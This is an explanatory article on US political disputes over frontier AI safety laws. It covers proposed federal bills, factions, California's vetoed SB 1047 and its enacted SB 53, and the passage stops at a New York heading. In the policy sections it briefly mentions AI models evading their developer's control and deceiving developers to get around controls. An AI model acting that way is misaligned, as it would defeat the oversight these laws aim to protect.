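# Political conflict over proposed safety controls on frontier AI

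## What is being proposed, and what it means for a proposal to become political

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Laws mostly define it by the computing power used in training, the developer's revenue, or both. Since 2023, governments, researchers and some of the companies that build these models have proposed safety controls, which are rules or institutions meant to limit severe harm from the models.

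Two American texts show how widely such proposals differ. SB 53, a law that California adopted in 2025, requires large developers to publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. No official has to approve the plan before the developer releases its model. In October 2026 Anthropic, itself a frontier developer, pitched a stricter draft bill to members of Congress. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which relays reporting by Politico, the bill would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to halt a model that poses a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. A careless company could therefore lose a product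 under the draft bill, whereas under SB 53 it risks embarrassment and a fine.

### Controls, from light to heavy

| Control | What it requires | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The developer publishes a safety plan and, in some versions, its test results | The developer, mostly in staff time and in having to answer for what it wrote |
| Incident reporting | The developer tells an agency when something goes seriously wrong | The developer, in legal exposure and reputation; the agency, which needs people able to read the reports |
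| Audit | Outside evaluators or officials test the models and the company's practices | The developer, which gives access and may pay the fee |
| Liability | Courts make a developer pay for harm that reasonable care would have prevented | Careless developers and their insurers, after the harm; without the rule, victims carry more of it |
| Licensing | A regulator must approve a model before release, or may block it | The developer, through delay; customers, who wait; taxpayers, who fund the regulator's expertise |
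| Pause or ban | Developers stop training or releasing some class of model | Developers, investors and anyone who would have gained from the models |

The order is rough because a liability rule leaves every release decision to the company, yet one large judgment could cost it more than years of paperwork. Liability was among the main points of dispute over SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Audits also vary widely. Anthropic's draft would let the labs pay their own evaluators as long as the payment does not depend on the result. This would spare taxpayers the expense, but evaluators would still depend on the labs for future contracts.

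Most bills combine several of these controls. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes the Frontier Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July 2026. It would scale audits to a company's revenue and resources and let the commerce secretary suspend development that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the AI Kill Switch Act, also bipartisan, would require developers to keep a working means of shutting their systems down and let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went furthest and proposed a permanent ban on "superintelligence", which they define as systems that match or exceed human cognitive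 performance.

Senate leaders were meanwhile discussing a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer is taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report, says the negotiators had also considered a power to block unsafe models, which companies could challenge in federal court. In exchange for that power, federal law would displace state laws, which is known as preemption. Reuters judged the measure unlikely to pass because President Trump had just said that existing authorities were adequate. By mid-October Congress had passed none of these bills.

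### Politicisation, frames, salience and securitisation

Any bill is political in the everyday sense, but political scientists use "politicisation" more narrowly, for a process in which an issue gains public attention, more actors get involved, and those actors divide into opposed camps. All three elements must be present, so a technical standard disputed only by lobbyists and civil servants does not qualify, nor does a disaster that everyone notices but nobody disagrees about. Scholars of the European Union developed this definition for a field that officials and lawyers had long dominated. It fits AI reasonably well because AI safety was also a specialist concern for years.

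Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat (2025), in *Creating certainty where there is none*, apply the three-part test to AI and judge it thoroughly politicised since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. On actors and division that seems right. On attention the evidence is thinner, since their own material is 31 texts by technology commentators, who are the last people one would expect to ignore AI. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, looked where attention is scarcer. They searched about 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between 2023 and 2026 for talk of AI and work. Such talk rose over the period and still made up less than one per cent of all speeches in 2026. (They did not measure talk of catastrophic risk, which could be rarer or more common.)

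Partisan polarisation is the special case in which the opposing camps line up with political parties. An issue can be highly politicised without it, as AI was in the United States in September 2026, when the dispute divided the Republican coalition. Sanders, a socialist, and Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, both called for significant restrictions on AI at the same Washington conference, while Trump dismissed calls for a slowdown.

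Elsewhere, parties' positions are clearer, at least on AI and work. Chueri and Törnberg found that conservative, liberal and Christian-democratic parties promoted adoption and investment, while the radical left called for regulation and restriction. Social democrats saw threat and opportunity about equally but leaned towards adoption. The radical right also favoured adoption, although earlier research had linked exposure to automation with votes for these parties. Parties in government were more positive about AI than parties in opposition, after controlling for party family, country and year. Some positions that look ideological may therefore change when a party wins or loses office.

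A frame is a way of presenting an issue that selects what the problem is, who is to blame and what should be done. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, used a language model to sort the harms that news articles reported between January 2022 and October 2024. Right-leaning American outlets focused most on misuse by malicious actors, while left-leaning outlets focused most on social, economic and environmental damage. Before hearing of any particular bill, someone who reads only the right-leaning outlets will tend to think of police and foreign enemies, while someone who reads only the left-leaning ones will tend to think of employers and electricity costs. The researchers could retrieve only 17.5 per cent of the articles they had identified, partly because of paywalls, so the sample leans towards free outlets.

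Salience is the weight people give an issue relative to others, as distinct from their opinion on it. A voter can favour strict testing of AI models without ever basing a vote on it, so politicians who confuse salience with opinion will misread polls.

An issue is securitised when someone presents it as a threat to survival and an audience therefore accepts measures outside ordinary politics. Jacob Coxon presented AI as such a threat when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that it could kill everyone. Trump, whose acceptance would have counted for most, called the idea of an AI takeover a "hoax". The claim that China will dominate the United States unless American firms move faster has a similar form, but it is an argument for giving up controls.

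### The camps

Investors and firms that want light national rules have the most money. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a field guide from the Higher Ground Institute, names the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as the main funders of Leading the Future, a super PAC, which may spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. These investors and firms argue that AI will bring abundance, that regulation protects incumbents and helps China, and that one federal law should replace a patchwork of state ones. The point about incumbents is worth considering, because a compliance office costs a start-up proportionally far more than it costs a large company. But it is an odd argument for Brockman to fund, since OpenAI is clearly an incumbent.

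Groups worried about catastrophic risk argue that advanced AI could escape human control or help someone kill on a large scale. They say binding rules must be in place before that happens, because there may be no chance to correct the mistake afterwards. Their best-known advocate is Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning. Much of their funding comes from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation with roots in effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar), and Anthropic pays for a good part of their political activity. Anthropic sells the models that the rules would cover and would have to compete under them, which is a reason to read its drafts closely, but its commercial interest does not make the risk any smaller.

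Critics who focus on present harms, such as the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, point to biased hiring and policing systems, surveillance, exploited workers and the environmental cost of data centres. Many of them regard talk of future superintelligence as a distraction that suits AI companies. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) traces much of the quarrel between this camp and the catastrophic-risk camp to a single disagreement about how likely uncontrollable AI is. It also notes that the two camps support many of the same policies.

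In Gage's account, left-wing populists accept the technology but object to who controls it, and they have pressed their case mainly by campaigning to halt new data centres. Teachers' unions and some AI-industry employees fund part of their work. Conservative populists share the dislike of large technology firms. Mint's *MAGA is divided over the promise and perils of AI* groups their other objections into practical ones, about jobs and about children in manipulative relationships with chatbots, and spiritual ones, such as Senator Josh Hawley's attacks on "transhumanism". The camp includes more than the party's rebels, and The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* counts the governors of Florida and Utah among the sceptics.

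Officials concerned with national power ask how a control would affect the American lead over China. Their strongest argument is that if a rival ignored a slowdown, the country would be weaker and the world no safer. This concern need not lead them to oppose controls. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, has said that Congress can guard against the most serious threats without harming the American lead, and Bannon uses the worry about China to argue for cutting it off from American AI.

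People disagree about who belongs under which label. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) places both Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, among the effective altruists. An earlier edition of the guide by Gage describes Yudkowsky's institute, which wants to shut down frontier development, as at odds with Anthropic. Some labels are used mainly as attacks. Opponents use "doomer" to deride people worried about catastrophe, and a Defense Department post in September 2026 set "Americanism" against "effective altruism". The meaning of "safety" has also changed. In 2024 Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* described how parts of the right had come to see guardrails on chatbots as "woke" censorship. By 2026 Gage listed four meanings of the word: preventing extinction, preventing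 discrimination, protecting children and, to the technology right, a disguise for regulatory capture (rules that the regulated firms have shaped for themselves).

### Four triggers of partisan conflict

American state legislatures took up AI before either party had a settled position on it. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026, *Policy & Internet*), used that period to study how party lines form. They invited 7,355 state legislators to take a survey in December 2021, and 129, from 44 states, responded. They then examined four cases of enacted regulation in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado between 2019 and 2022, using hearings, testimony and votes.

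In the survey, 65 per cent of the legislators wanted to start regulating AI now, with no significant difference between the parties, and 76 per cent of Democrats and 70 per cent of Republicans called its social and ethical risks a major concern. The parties disagreed more about how to regulate it, with 67 per cent of Democrats and 38 per cent of Republicans preferring formal government regulation.

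About 2 per cent of those invited took part, or roughly 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans. With groups that small, a gap between the parties must be close to 20 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The gap over formal regulation is large enough. The findings of agreement are weaker, because a survey of this size would miss a moderate disagreement.

The argument relies more on the case studies. The paper draws on them and on earlier research to derive four partisan triggers, each of which can set off party conflict or, if handled differently, restrain it.

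A proposal can become political when people disagree about what problem it should solve. A 2019 Idaho bill covered software that estimates whether a defendant is safe to release before trial. Its supporters first presented it as a remedy for racial bias and wanted proof that the tools were free of it. Opponents answered that the bias was speculative. The sponsor, a Republican, retreated to transparency, meaning the right to look inside the "black box", and the Republican-dominated legislature passed the amended bill unanimously.

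The choice of policy tool can also make a proposal political. In 2019 Illinois required employers to notify applicants and get their consent before using AI to analyse video interviews, and both parties voted for the law. Two years later an amendment required employers to report applicants' race and ethnicity to the state if they relied on AI alone to choose whom to interview in person. Although the amendment contained no enforcement provisions, a small bloc of Republicans voted against it. Some legislators had objected to the burden on small firms.

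Colorado's experience shows that who takes part in a debate can affect whether legislators divide along party lines. In 2021 the state considered a bill on insurers' use of AI in pricing. Ten insurance associations and two chambers of commerce were among its critics, while twelve civil-rights, consumer and economic-justice groups spoke in favour. No academic testified, and the vote followed party lines. A year later the state considered restrictions on facial recognition. Six academics supported restrictions, and a police chiefs' association wanted a pause on new purchases. The only opposing witnesses came from the security industry and Clearview AI, a developer with little lobbying experience, and Republicans were divided. Industry can also push for regulation. In Idaho, the trade body for bail insurers, whose business suffers when courts release defendants without bail, helped draft a regulatory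 bill.

The remaining trigger is the policy subsystem in which a proposal is placed. A subsystem is an established field, such as criminal justice or insurance, with its own actors, habits and long-standing disputes. AI can fit into several subsystems, so a sponsor can look for the one where a bill will face the least opposition, which the authors call "subsystem shopping". Colorado's facial recognition bill covered schools as well as the police, so it avoided some of the usual partisan conflict over policing.

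In practice the triggers occur together. The two Colorado bills differed in their witnesses, field and tools, so it is unclear which difference changed Republican votes. Jacobson and colleagues studied only bills that passed, and none of the four cases concerned frontier models. The researchers also suspect that some of the early agreement was "pseudo-consensus", in which Republicans accepted a light rule as final and Democrats accepted it as a first step.

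Applied to frontier AI, their findings suggest that a duty to publish a safety plan should win votes in both parties, and that a power to stop a release should divide them. The bills of 2026 fit this only in part. The Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act both contain a power to stop, and both have sponsors from each party, though a handful of sponsors is much easier to find than a majority. Colorado's facial recognition bill, which paused purchases outright, had already shown that a strict measure can win Republican votes when the industry's users do not unite against it.

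## California's SB 1047, 2024: the veto of a liability bill

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Both chambers of the California legislature passed it at the end of August, and Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) notes that the bill would have become a de facto national standard because Congress had done nothing comparable. Much of the public argument concerned clauses that Wiener had already dropped or that no draft contained.

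### What the bill required

The final version, the California State Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and that computing power cost more than $100 million at market prices. A company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model (trained it further) took on a developer's duties only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency would revise the computing thresholds every year, but the dollar amounts would change only with inflation.

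The bill required a developer, before training such a model, to secure it against theft and misuse, build a means of shutting it down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe how the developer would test for "critical harm" and when it would order a shutdown. The developer had to follow the protocol and publish a redacted copy. Before release, it had to assess the model, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to install safeguards. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model or use it internally except to train and test it. The bill did not require government approval before training or release.

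The bill's definition of critical harm covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model that acted with little human oversight and in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The definition included "other grave harms" of comparable severity, but excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

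Under the bill, an outside auditor would check each developer's compliance every year from 2026. A senior officer would have to sign a yearly statement of compliance, and the developer would have 72 hours to tell the attorney general about a safety incident such as the theft of a model. Operators of large computing clusters would have to identify customers who used enough capacity to train a covered model. Employees and contractors could report violations to the state without retaliation. They could also report an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if nobody had broken a law or the model was too small for the rest of the bill to cover.

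The attorney general would enforce the bill and could sue for up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30 per cent for a repeat violation. For a model at the $100 million threshold, the maximum would be $10 million and then $30 million. These penalties applied only if the violation had caused death, injury, theft or damage to property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The state could also claim damages. To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would consider the quality of its protocol, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with those of similar developers. Companies could write their own rules, but a company with weak rules would find it harder to defend itself after a disaster.

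### The amendments of summer 2024

The bill went through ten major revisions, according to *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024). Some made it stricter. For example, staff of a California State Assembly committee proposed ending a "limited duty exemption" that would have let developers avoid most of the rules if they judged their own models safe.

The most politically important changes to the bill came on 15 August, and many of them followed a July letter from Anthropic (2024), a company the bill would regulate. In it, Anthropic declined to support the bill as it stood. Its executives had spent months drafting a safety policy of the kind the bill required, but the first product launch under that policy exposed many ambiguities. The company thought a new state agency with no experience of building models could easily prescribe the wrong things. It asked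 the state not to dictate what safety protocols contained, and to hold a developer liable if a poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe.

Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with investments in nearly 100 AI companies, also raised objections in a letter to Wiener on 2 August. Calvin explained the resulting changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's three sponsoring organisations.

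| Objection | Earlier draft | Final bill |
|---|---|---|
| The state would punish companies before any harm, in a field without settled methods (Anthropic) | Penalties without any harm | Penalties only after harm or an imminent threat |
| Officers could face criminal charges (Andreessen Horowitz) | Certification under penalty of perjury | A signed statement of compliance |
| A new regulator would have too much latitude (both) | A Frontier Model Division | An existing agency takes over its main tasks, under a nine-member board |
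| Nobody can foresee everything a model might do | "Reasonable assurance" of safety | "Reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence law |
| Small firms that adapt existing models would become liable (Andreessen Horowitz) | No permanent dollar floor for fine-tuning | A floor of $10 million |
| Developers cannot list every test before a long training run (Anthropic) | Specific tests set out before training | Tests recorded before release |

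Wiener also dropped a rule on uniform pricing for computing power, which had little to do with catastrophes. Anthropic had asked him to lengthen the 72-hour deadline and delete the customer checks, but he kept both.

The change to enforcement was smaller than some supporters suggested. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* said the attorney general could now sue only once critical harm was imminent or had occurred, but the restriction applied only to penalties, and injury or property damage well short of critical harm would satisfy it. The attorney general could still ask a court for an injunction against any violation, a power that Anthropic (2024) described to Newsom on 21 August as "still a vector for overreach". Calvin answered that Californian courts grant injunctions only against acts that threaten irreparable injury.

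### Supporters and opponents

In May the Senate passed an early version by 32 votes to 1, according to LAist's *California’s big AI regulation bill*. By late August the bill faced organised opposition. The Wikipedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* gives the final tallies as 48 to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate. Press releases issued at the time by Senator Scott Wiener's office differ by about a vote. *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* gives 49 to 15 in the Assembly, and *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor* gives 29 to 9 in the Senate. California legislators can add or change votes after a roll call, which may explain the difference.

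All the bill's authors were Democrats, but two Republicans, Marie Waldron and Devon Mathis, voted for it in the Assembly, according to the roll call published by FastDemocracy. More than a dozen Assembly Democrats did not vote for it. The split was sharper among national politicians. Eight California Democrats in the US House asked Newsom to veto the bill, and two of them, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), wrote again after the August amendments to say that it still should not pass. Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, and London Breed, the mayor of San Francisco, also opposed it, while Elon Musk supported it (Ghaffary, 2024, *Landmark bill aimed at stopping AI from causing ‘severe harm’*).

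The dispute divided the Democrats, who controlled the legislature and the governorship, rather than following the party gap over formal regulation that Jacobson and colleagues had found among state legislators. Local economic interest is part of the explanation, since Pelosi, Lofgren, Eshoo and their colleague Ro Khanna all represented the Bay Area, but Wiener did too. Christian Grose, a political scientist quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024), described Wiener as caught between experts who warned of danger and constituents whose pay came from AI.

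Companies mostly took positions that matched their business interests. Anthropic told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain. It already had a protocol of the kind the bill required, so it would have had to change little to comply. OpenAI opposed the bill and argued for federal rules. Google and Meta also opposed it. Meta let outsiders download its Llama models, so it was the most exposed to liability for altered copies. Microsoft told KQED that it had no position and would prefer federal legislation. Musk was an exception to the pattern, since he supported the bill even though his company xAI would have had to comply.

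Investors almost uniformly opposed the bill. NVCA (2024), the venture capital association, warned of "severe unintended consequences" for start-ups, and Y Combinator, which funds and trains new companies, organised founders against it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce called the bill's requirements premature and said they duplicated federal work (*U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047*, 2024).

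Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, backed the bill. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, opposed it. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA and many Hollywood performers urged Newsom to sign, although the bill did not address digital replicas of actors, their main dispute with AI companies.

### The objections and the text

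Several of the objections depended on the claim that the bill would cover start-ups. Andreessen Horowitz argued that many young AI companies had raised well over $100 million to train models. The threshold, however, applied to the computing cost of training a single model, which is a much higher bar than total funds raised. The firm also wrote that three existing models exceeded the limit of 3 × 10^25 operations, but that limit applied to fine-tuning, and the models it listed had used that computing power in their original training. Its complaint that the bill set no minimum dollar cost for fine-tuning was better founded, and the August amendments added one.

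A developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numerical parameters that let anyone run and alter a copy. Some critics thought the bill's shutdown rule would make publishing weights impossible, because nobody can recall a published file. The final bill limited shutdown to copies under the developer's control. But a developer would also have had to take reasonable care that altered copies would not cause critical harm, and people who have the weights can train the safeguards away. If a model could help with a biological weapon, a company might have been legally able to sell access through its own servers but not to publish the weights.

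The sponsors replied that a developer would be liable only if its model had "materially enabled" the harm, and that anyone who spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning a model would become responsible for it themselves. Those limits would have protected the developers of most open-weight models, but not of the most dangerous ones. Lofgren and Eshoo were right that the bill gave developers of highly capable models a reason to keep them closed. Supporters could accept that and still think it was the right result. Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI disagreed, and he dismissed the August changes as "more about optics than substance".

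The claim that developers could go to jail had a basis in the July draft, which required an officer to certify, under penalty of perjury, how much harm a model might cause and how likely its safeguards were to fail. Wiener replied that perjury requires a deliberate falsehood. Andreessen Horowitz conceded most of that point but argued that an officer who left out some remote danger might still face charges. This argument was weak, since a forecast that turns out wrong is not a lie. The firm argued more convincingly that lawyers would pad every certificate with so many imaginable risks that it would be useless to the state. After 15 August the bill created no new crime, although the existing law against filing false documents with a public agency still applied.

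Opponents asked why a developer should be liable for what a criminal does with its product. Anthropic addressed this objection in its July letter by comparing AI models with laptops. If a terrorist uses a laptop to plan an attack, courts do not blame the manufacturer, because it has no realistic way of preventing the attack. An AI developer can in principle train its model to refuse to help, so it has a duty to try. This argument is persuasive for models that stay on a company's servers, but weaker for open-weight models, because users can undo that training.

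Brookings judged that the bill largely clarified a duty of reasonable care that developers already had. Andreessen Horowitz answered that contracts between developers and users limit that duty in practice. The investors had a point, because the bill would have voided contract terms that waived a developer's liability or shifted it to customers. But the legal authority they cited concerned purely financial losses, and the bill was mainly about deaths and physical destruction. In those cases, a developer's contract with a user does little to bar claims by other people who were harmed.

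**Speculative risk.** Lofgren and Eshoo called AI safety "fundamentally an unsolved technical challenge" and saw no evidence to justify such a restrictive law. They wanted rules for demonstrable harms, such as scams and non-consensual pornography, and for the physical tools needed to make weapons. Wiener told KQED that people were already trying to attack power grids and build chemical weapons, and that the question was whether AI would make this easier. Anthropic expected that AI could be seriously misused within one to three years.

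The two sides were partly answering different questions. Testing methods were immature, which was a good reason not to let a state agency dictate them, but the amendments largely removed that possibility. Their immaturity was a weaker reason to let companies publish nothing or mislead the public about their tests. Auditors and judges would still have had to decide what reasonable care meant in a field with no agreed standard.

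Critics who focus on present harms had a related complaint. Wang (2024) pointed out in *Contesting AI Safety* that a model could count as safe under SB 1047 and still fail the standard of the White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which covers bias. But the legislature was considering roughly 50 AI bills that year, and others dealt with more immediate problems.

**Regulating models or uses.** Andreessen Horowitz argued that technology regulation normally begins when a product reaches consumers, and that the law should punish bad conduct whatever tool the offender used. Bioweapons and large cyberattacks were already crimes. Regulating use works well for a bank that uses AI to refuse loans, because the bank is easy to find and sue, but one more prohibition is unlikely to deter someone planning mass murder. The blogger thezvi also argued, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, that nobody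 could enforce limits on use once a dangerous system existed. The drawback of regulating models is that a developer must do the same paperwork for a powerful model that turns out to be harmless as for a dangerous one.

Andreessen Horowitz argued that the bill would drive companies out of California. It cited companies that had moved their headquarters or built new sites outside the state, and noted that Apple and Meta were withholding some AI products from the European Union. Wiener answered that the Bay Area's position was "not going to change" and that the bill would apply to developers elsewhere. The investors replied that the text required no connection to California. They were correct, and this was a drafting gap. But they also argued that the bill unconstitutionally burdened interstate commerce, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that a developer could escape it by moving to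 Texas. The bill never took effect, so it is unknown whether any companies would have left.

### Opposed polls

Both sides said the public supported them. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation, asked Californians about a bill under which AI companies would "conduct safety tests" and face liability for catastrophic harm if they "did not take appropriate precautions". Support was 59 per cent in July and 70 per cent by late August.

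The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, also ran a poll in August. It told respondents that SB 1047 would create a new regulatory agency and that "small startup companies" might pay tens of millions of dollars for failing to implement "orders from state bureaucrats". It also told them that some people expected such rules to drive away investment and jobs. In that poll, 28 per cent supported the bill and 46 per cent opposed it.

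The Chamber's wording was much further from the bill's text than the institute's. Drafts before mid-August did provide for a new agency, but developers only had to consider its guidance on their protocols. A $20 million penalty would have required either a repeat violation or a first violation involving a model that cost $200 million to train, and few people would call a company with that budget small. The institute's question described the bill's main duties fairly, but it mentioned no costs or opposing arguments, and safety tests are hard to object to in the abstract.

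Most respondents probably knew little about SB 1047 before the pollster described it, so each poll mostly measured reactions to its own description. Together, the polls suggest that Californians liked the idea of testing and accountability but disliked the idea of officials fining small businesses. Neither poll shows what voters would have thought after hearing the arguments on both sides. Polls like these could not establish Calvin's claim, made after the Assembly vote, that "the vast majority of Californians" backed the bill.

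### The veto

Newsom (2024) rejected several of the opponents' arguments in his veto message. He disagreed that there was "no problem here to solve", accepted that California might have to act without Congress, and wrote that the state could not wait for a catastrophe. He also called for safety protocols and enforceable consequences for "bad actors". He did not object to liability, the part of the bill that investors had fought hardest.

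Newsom's first reason was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, and that the bill would give the public a "false sense of security". The bill did leave this gap, because the agency could lower the computing threshold but not the $100 million floor, which was there to spare start-ups. Closing the gap would have brought in many more companies, and Newsom's message also warned against curtailing innovation.

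Newsom also objected that the bill took no account of whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. The first objection is accurate and restates the case for regulating uses. The second is misleading, because the bill's duties concerned a model's capacity for critical harm, and a shop that used a covered model to answer customers' emails would have had no duties. Finally, Newsom wanted a law based on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading. Wiener thought it "patently absurd" to suggest that the bill lacked evidence, and in his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, he complained that Newsom's veto message criticized the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough.

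The veto message did not propose the broader bill that its first argument implied, which has encouraged people to look for other motives. Brice described an intense lobbying campaign by the technology industry, and Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, another sponsor, attributed the veto to the industry's money and influence. KQED's *How California Lawmakers’ AI Bills Could Set a New Code of Conduct* noted before the veto that Newsom had recently signed an agreement with the chipmaker Nvidia. Wiener said the governor's office had not raised its criticisms while there was still time to amend the bill, although a Newsom spokesperson had said the office did not usually comment on pending legislation.

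These facts make it likely that Newsom weighed the industry's interests, and he nearly said so in his veto message, which opens by praising California's 32 leading AI companies. They do not show that lobbying changed his mind. He might instead have vetoed the bill because he sincerely thought it was badly designed, or because he wanted friends in Silicon Valley for a later campaign. He had also signed more than a dozen other AI bills in the preceding month, so he was not refusing to regulate the industry altogether.

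The legislature could have overridden the veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, or 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate. The Senate had passed the bill with more than 27 votes, but the Assembly had fallen six short of 54. Neither chamber held an override vote.

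## The state laws that passed, 2025–2026: California, New York and Illinois

Newsom signed California's SB 53, another of Wiener's bills on frontier AI, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. New York's RAISE Act followed in December, and Illinois adopted SB 315 in July 2026. All three are transparency laws, which require developers to disclose what they do rather than seek approval.

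### California: SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts how the state should regulate frontier models. Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047, led the group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley. Their June 2025 report recommended disclosure, incident reporting, whistleblower protections and independent evaluation. It cited the tobacco companies, which had concealed their knowledge that smoking caused lung cancer, as a reason not to let AI companies keep risk assessments private. Newsom had complained that SB 1047 lacked an empirical basis, and Wiener could now use the report as one.

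The Senate first approved SB 53 by 37 votes to 0, when the bill dealt with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. Wiener added the disclosure rules in July. The Senate's final vote was 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

The enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces, has two tiers. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning, must publish a basic report on each new model, tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, and not retaliate against safety staff who report dangers. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a "frontier AI framework" and follow it. In it, the company explains how it decides that a model could cause a catastrophe, what safeguards it then applies, how it protects the model's weights and how it uses outside evaluators. These larger developers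 must also summarise their risk assessments when they release a model and send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

The law sets no standard for frameworks. A company may weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. If it breaks its framework, fails to report an incident or misleads the public about catastrophic risk, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. A $1 million penalty is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company at the law's revenue threshold, and a much smaller share for the largest companies.

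SB 53's definition of a reportable incident omits the theft of a model unless it results in death or injury, so a foreign intelligence service could copy a model's weights without triggering a report. SB 1047 would have required developers to report such a theft. SB 53 does cover a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, even if no one has been hurt, as long as the deception occurs outside a test and materially raises catastrophic risk.

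Some of these limits were late concessions. In July, the bill would have required annual outside audits from 2030 and set the revenue threshold at $100 million, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The committee's September analysis, *SB 53* (2025), lists the concessions Wiener had since made to meet opponents' concerns. He had dropped the audits, raised the revenue threshold to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. He had also removed whistleblower protection for contractors, although many of the people who test models for dangerous abilities are contractors. One change made the bill stricter by lowering the threshold for a catastrophic risk from more than 100 people threatened to more than 50.

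Anthropic, which had never fully endorsed SB 1047, supported SB 53. It told the committee in a letter that the bill would formalise what Anthropic and other frontier companies already did, and that without the bill, competition might tempt them to disclose less. OpenAI wrote to Newsom in August 2025 asking California to accept comparable federal or European commitments as compliance. The final law partly allows this, since the state may accept a federal incident-reporting rule that is about as strict as its own. After Newsom signed the law, Meta called it a positive step.

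The trade associations were less accommodating. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) opposed it unless Wiener amended it further. These three complained that the revenue threshold left out small developers of dangerous models, and cited the Chinese company DeepSeek. A year earlier, the Chamber of Commerce had told poll respondents that SB 1047 might ruin small start-ups. It is hard to take both complaints at face value, but the newer one had support from Newsom's expert group, which had warned against thresholds based on a developer's size. The legislature conceded in its findings that smaller companies' models might pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that the state might then need another law (ETO AGORA, *California SB 53*,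 2025).

The associations also objected, less convincingly, to a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error". The law scales the penalty to the severity of the violation, excuses false statements made reasonably and in good faith, and lets a developer amend an incident report as it learns more. The associations had a better case for time to correct mistakes before paying a fine, which the law does not provide.

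### New York: the RAISE Act

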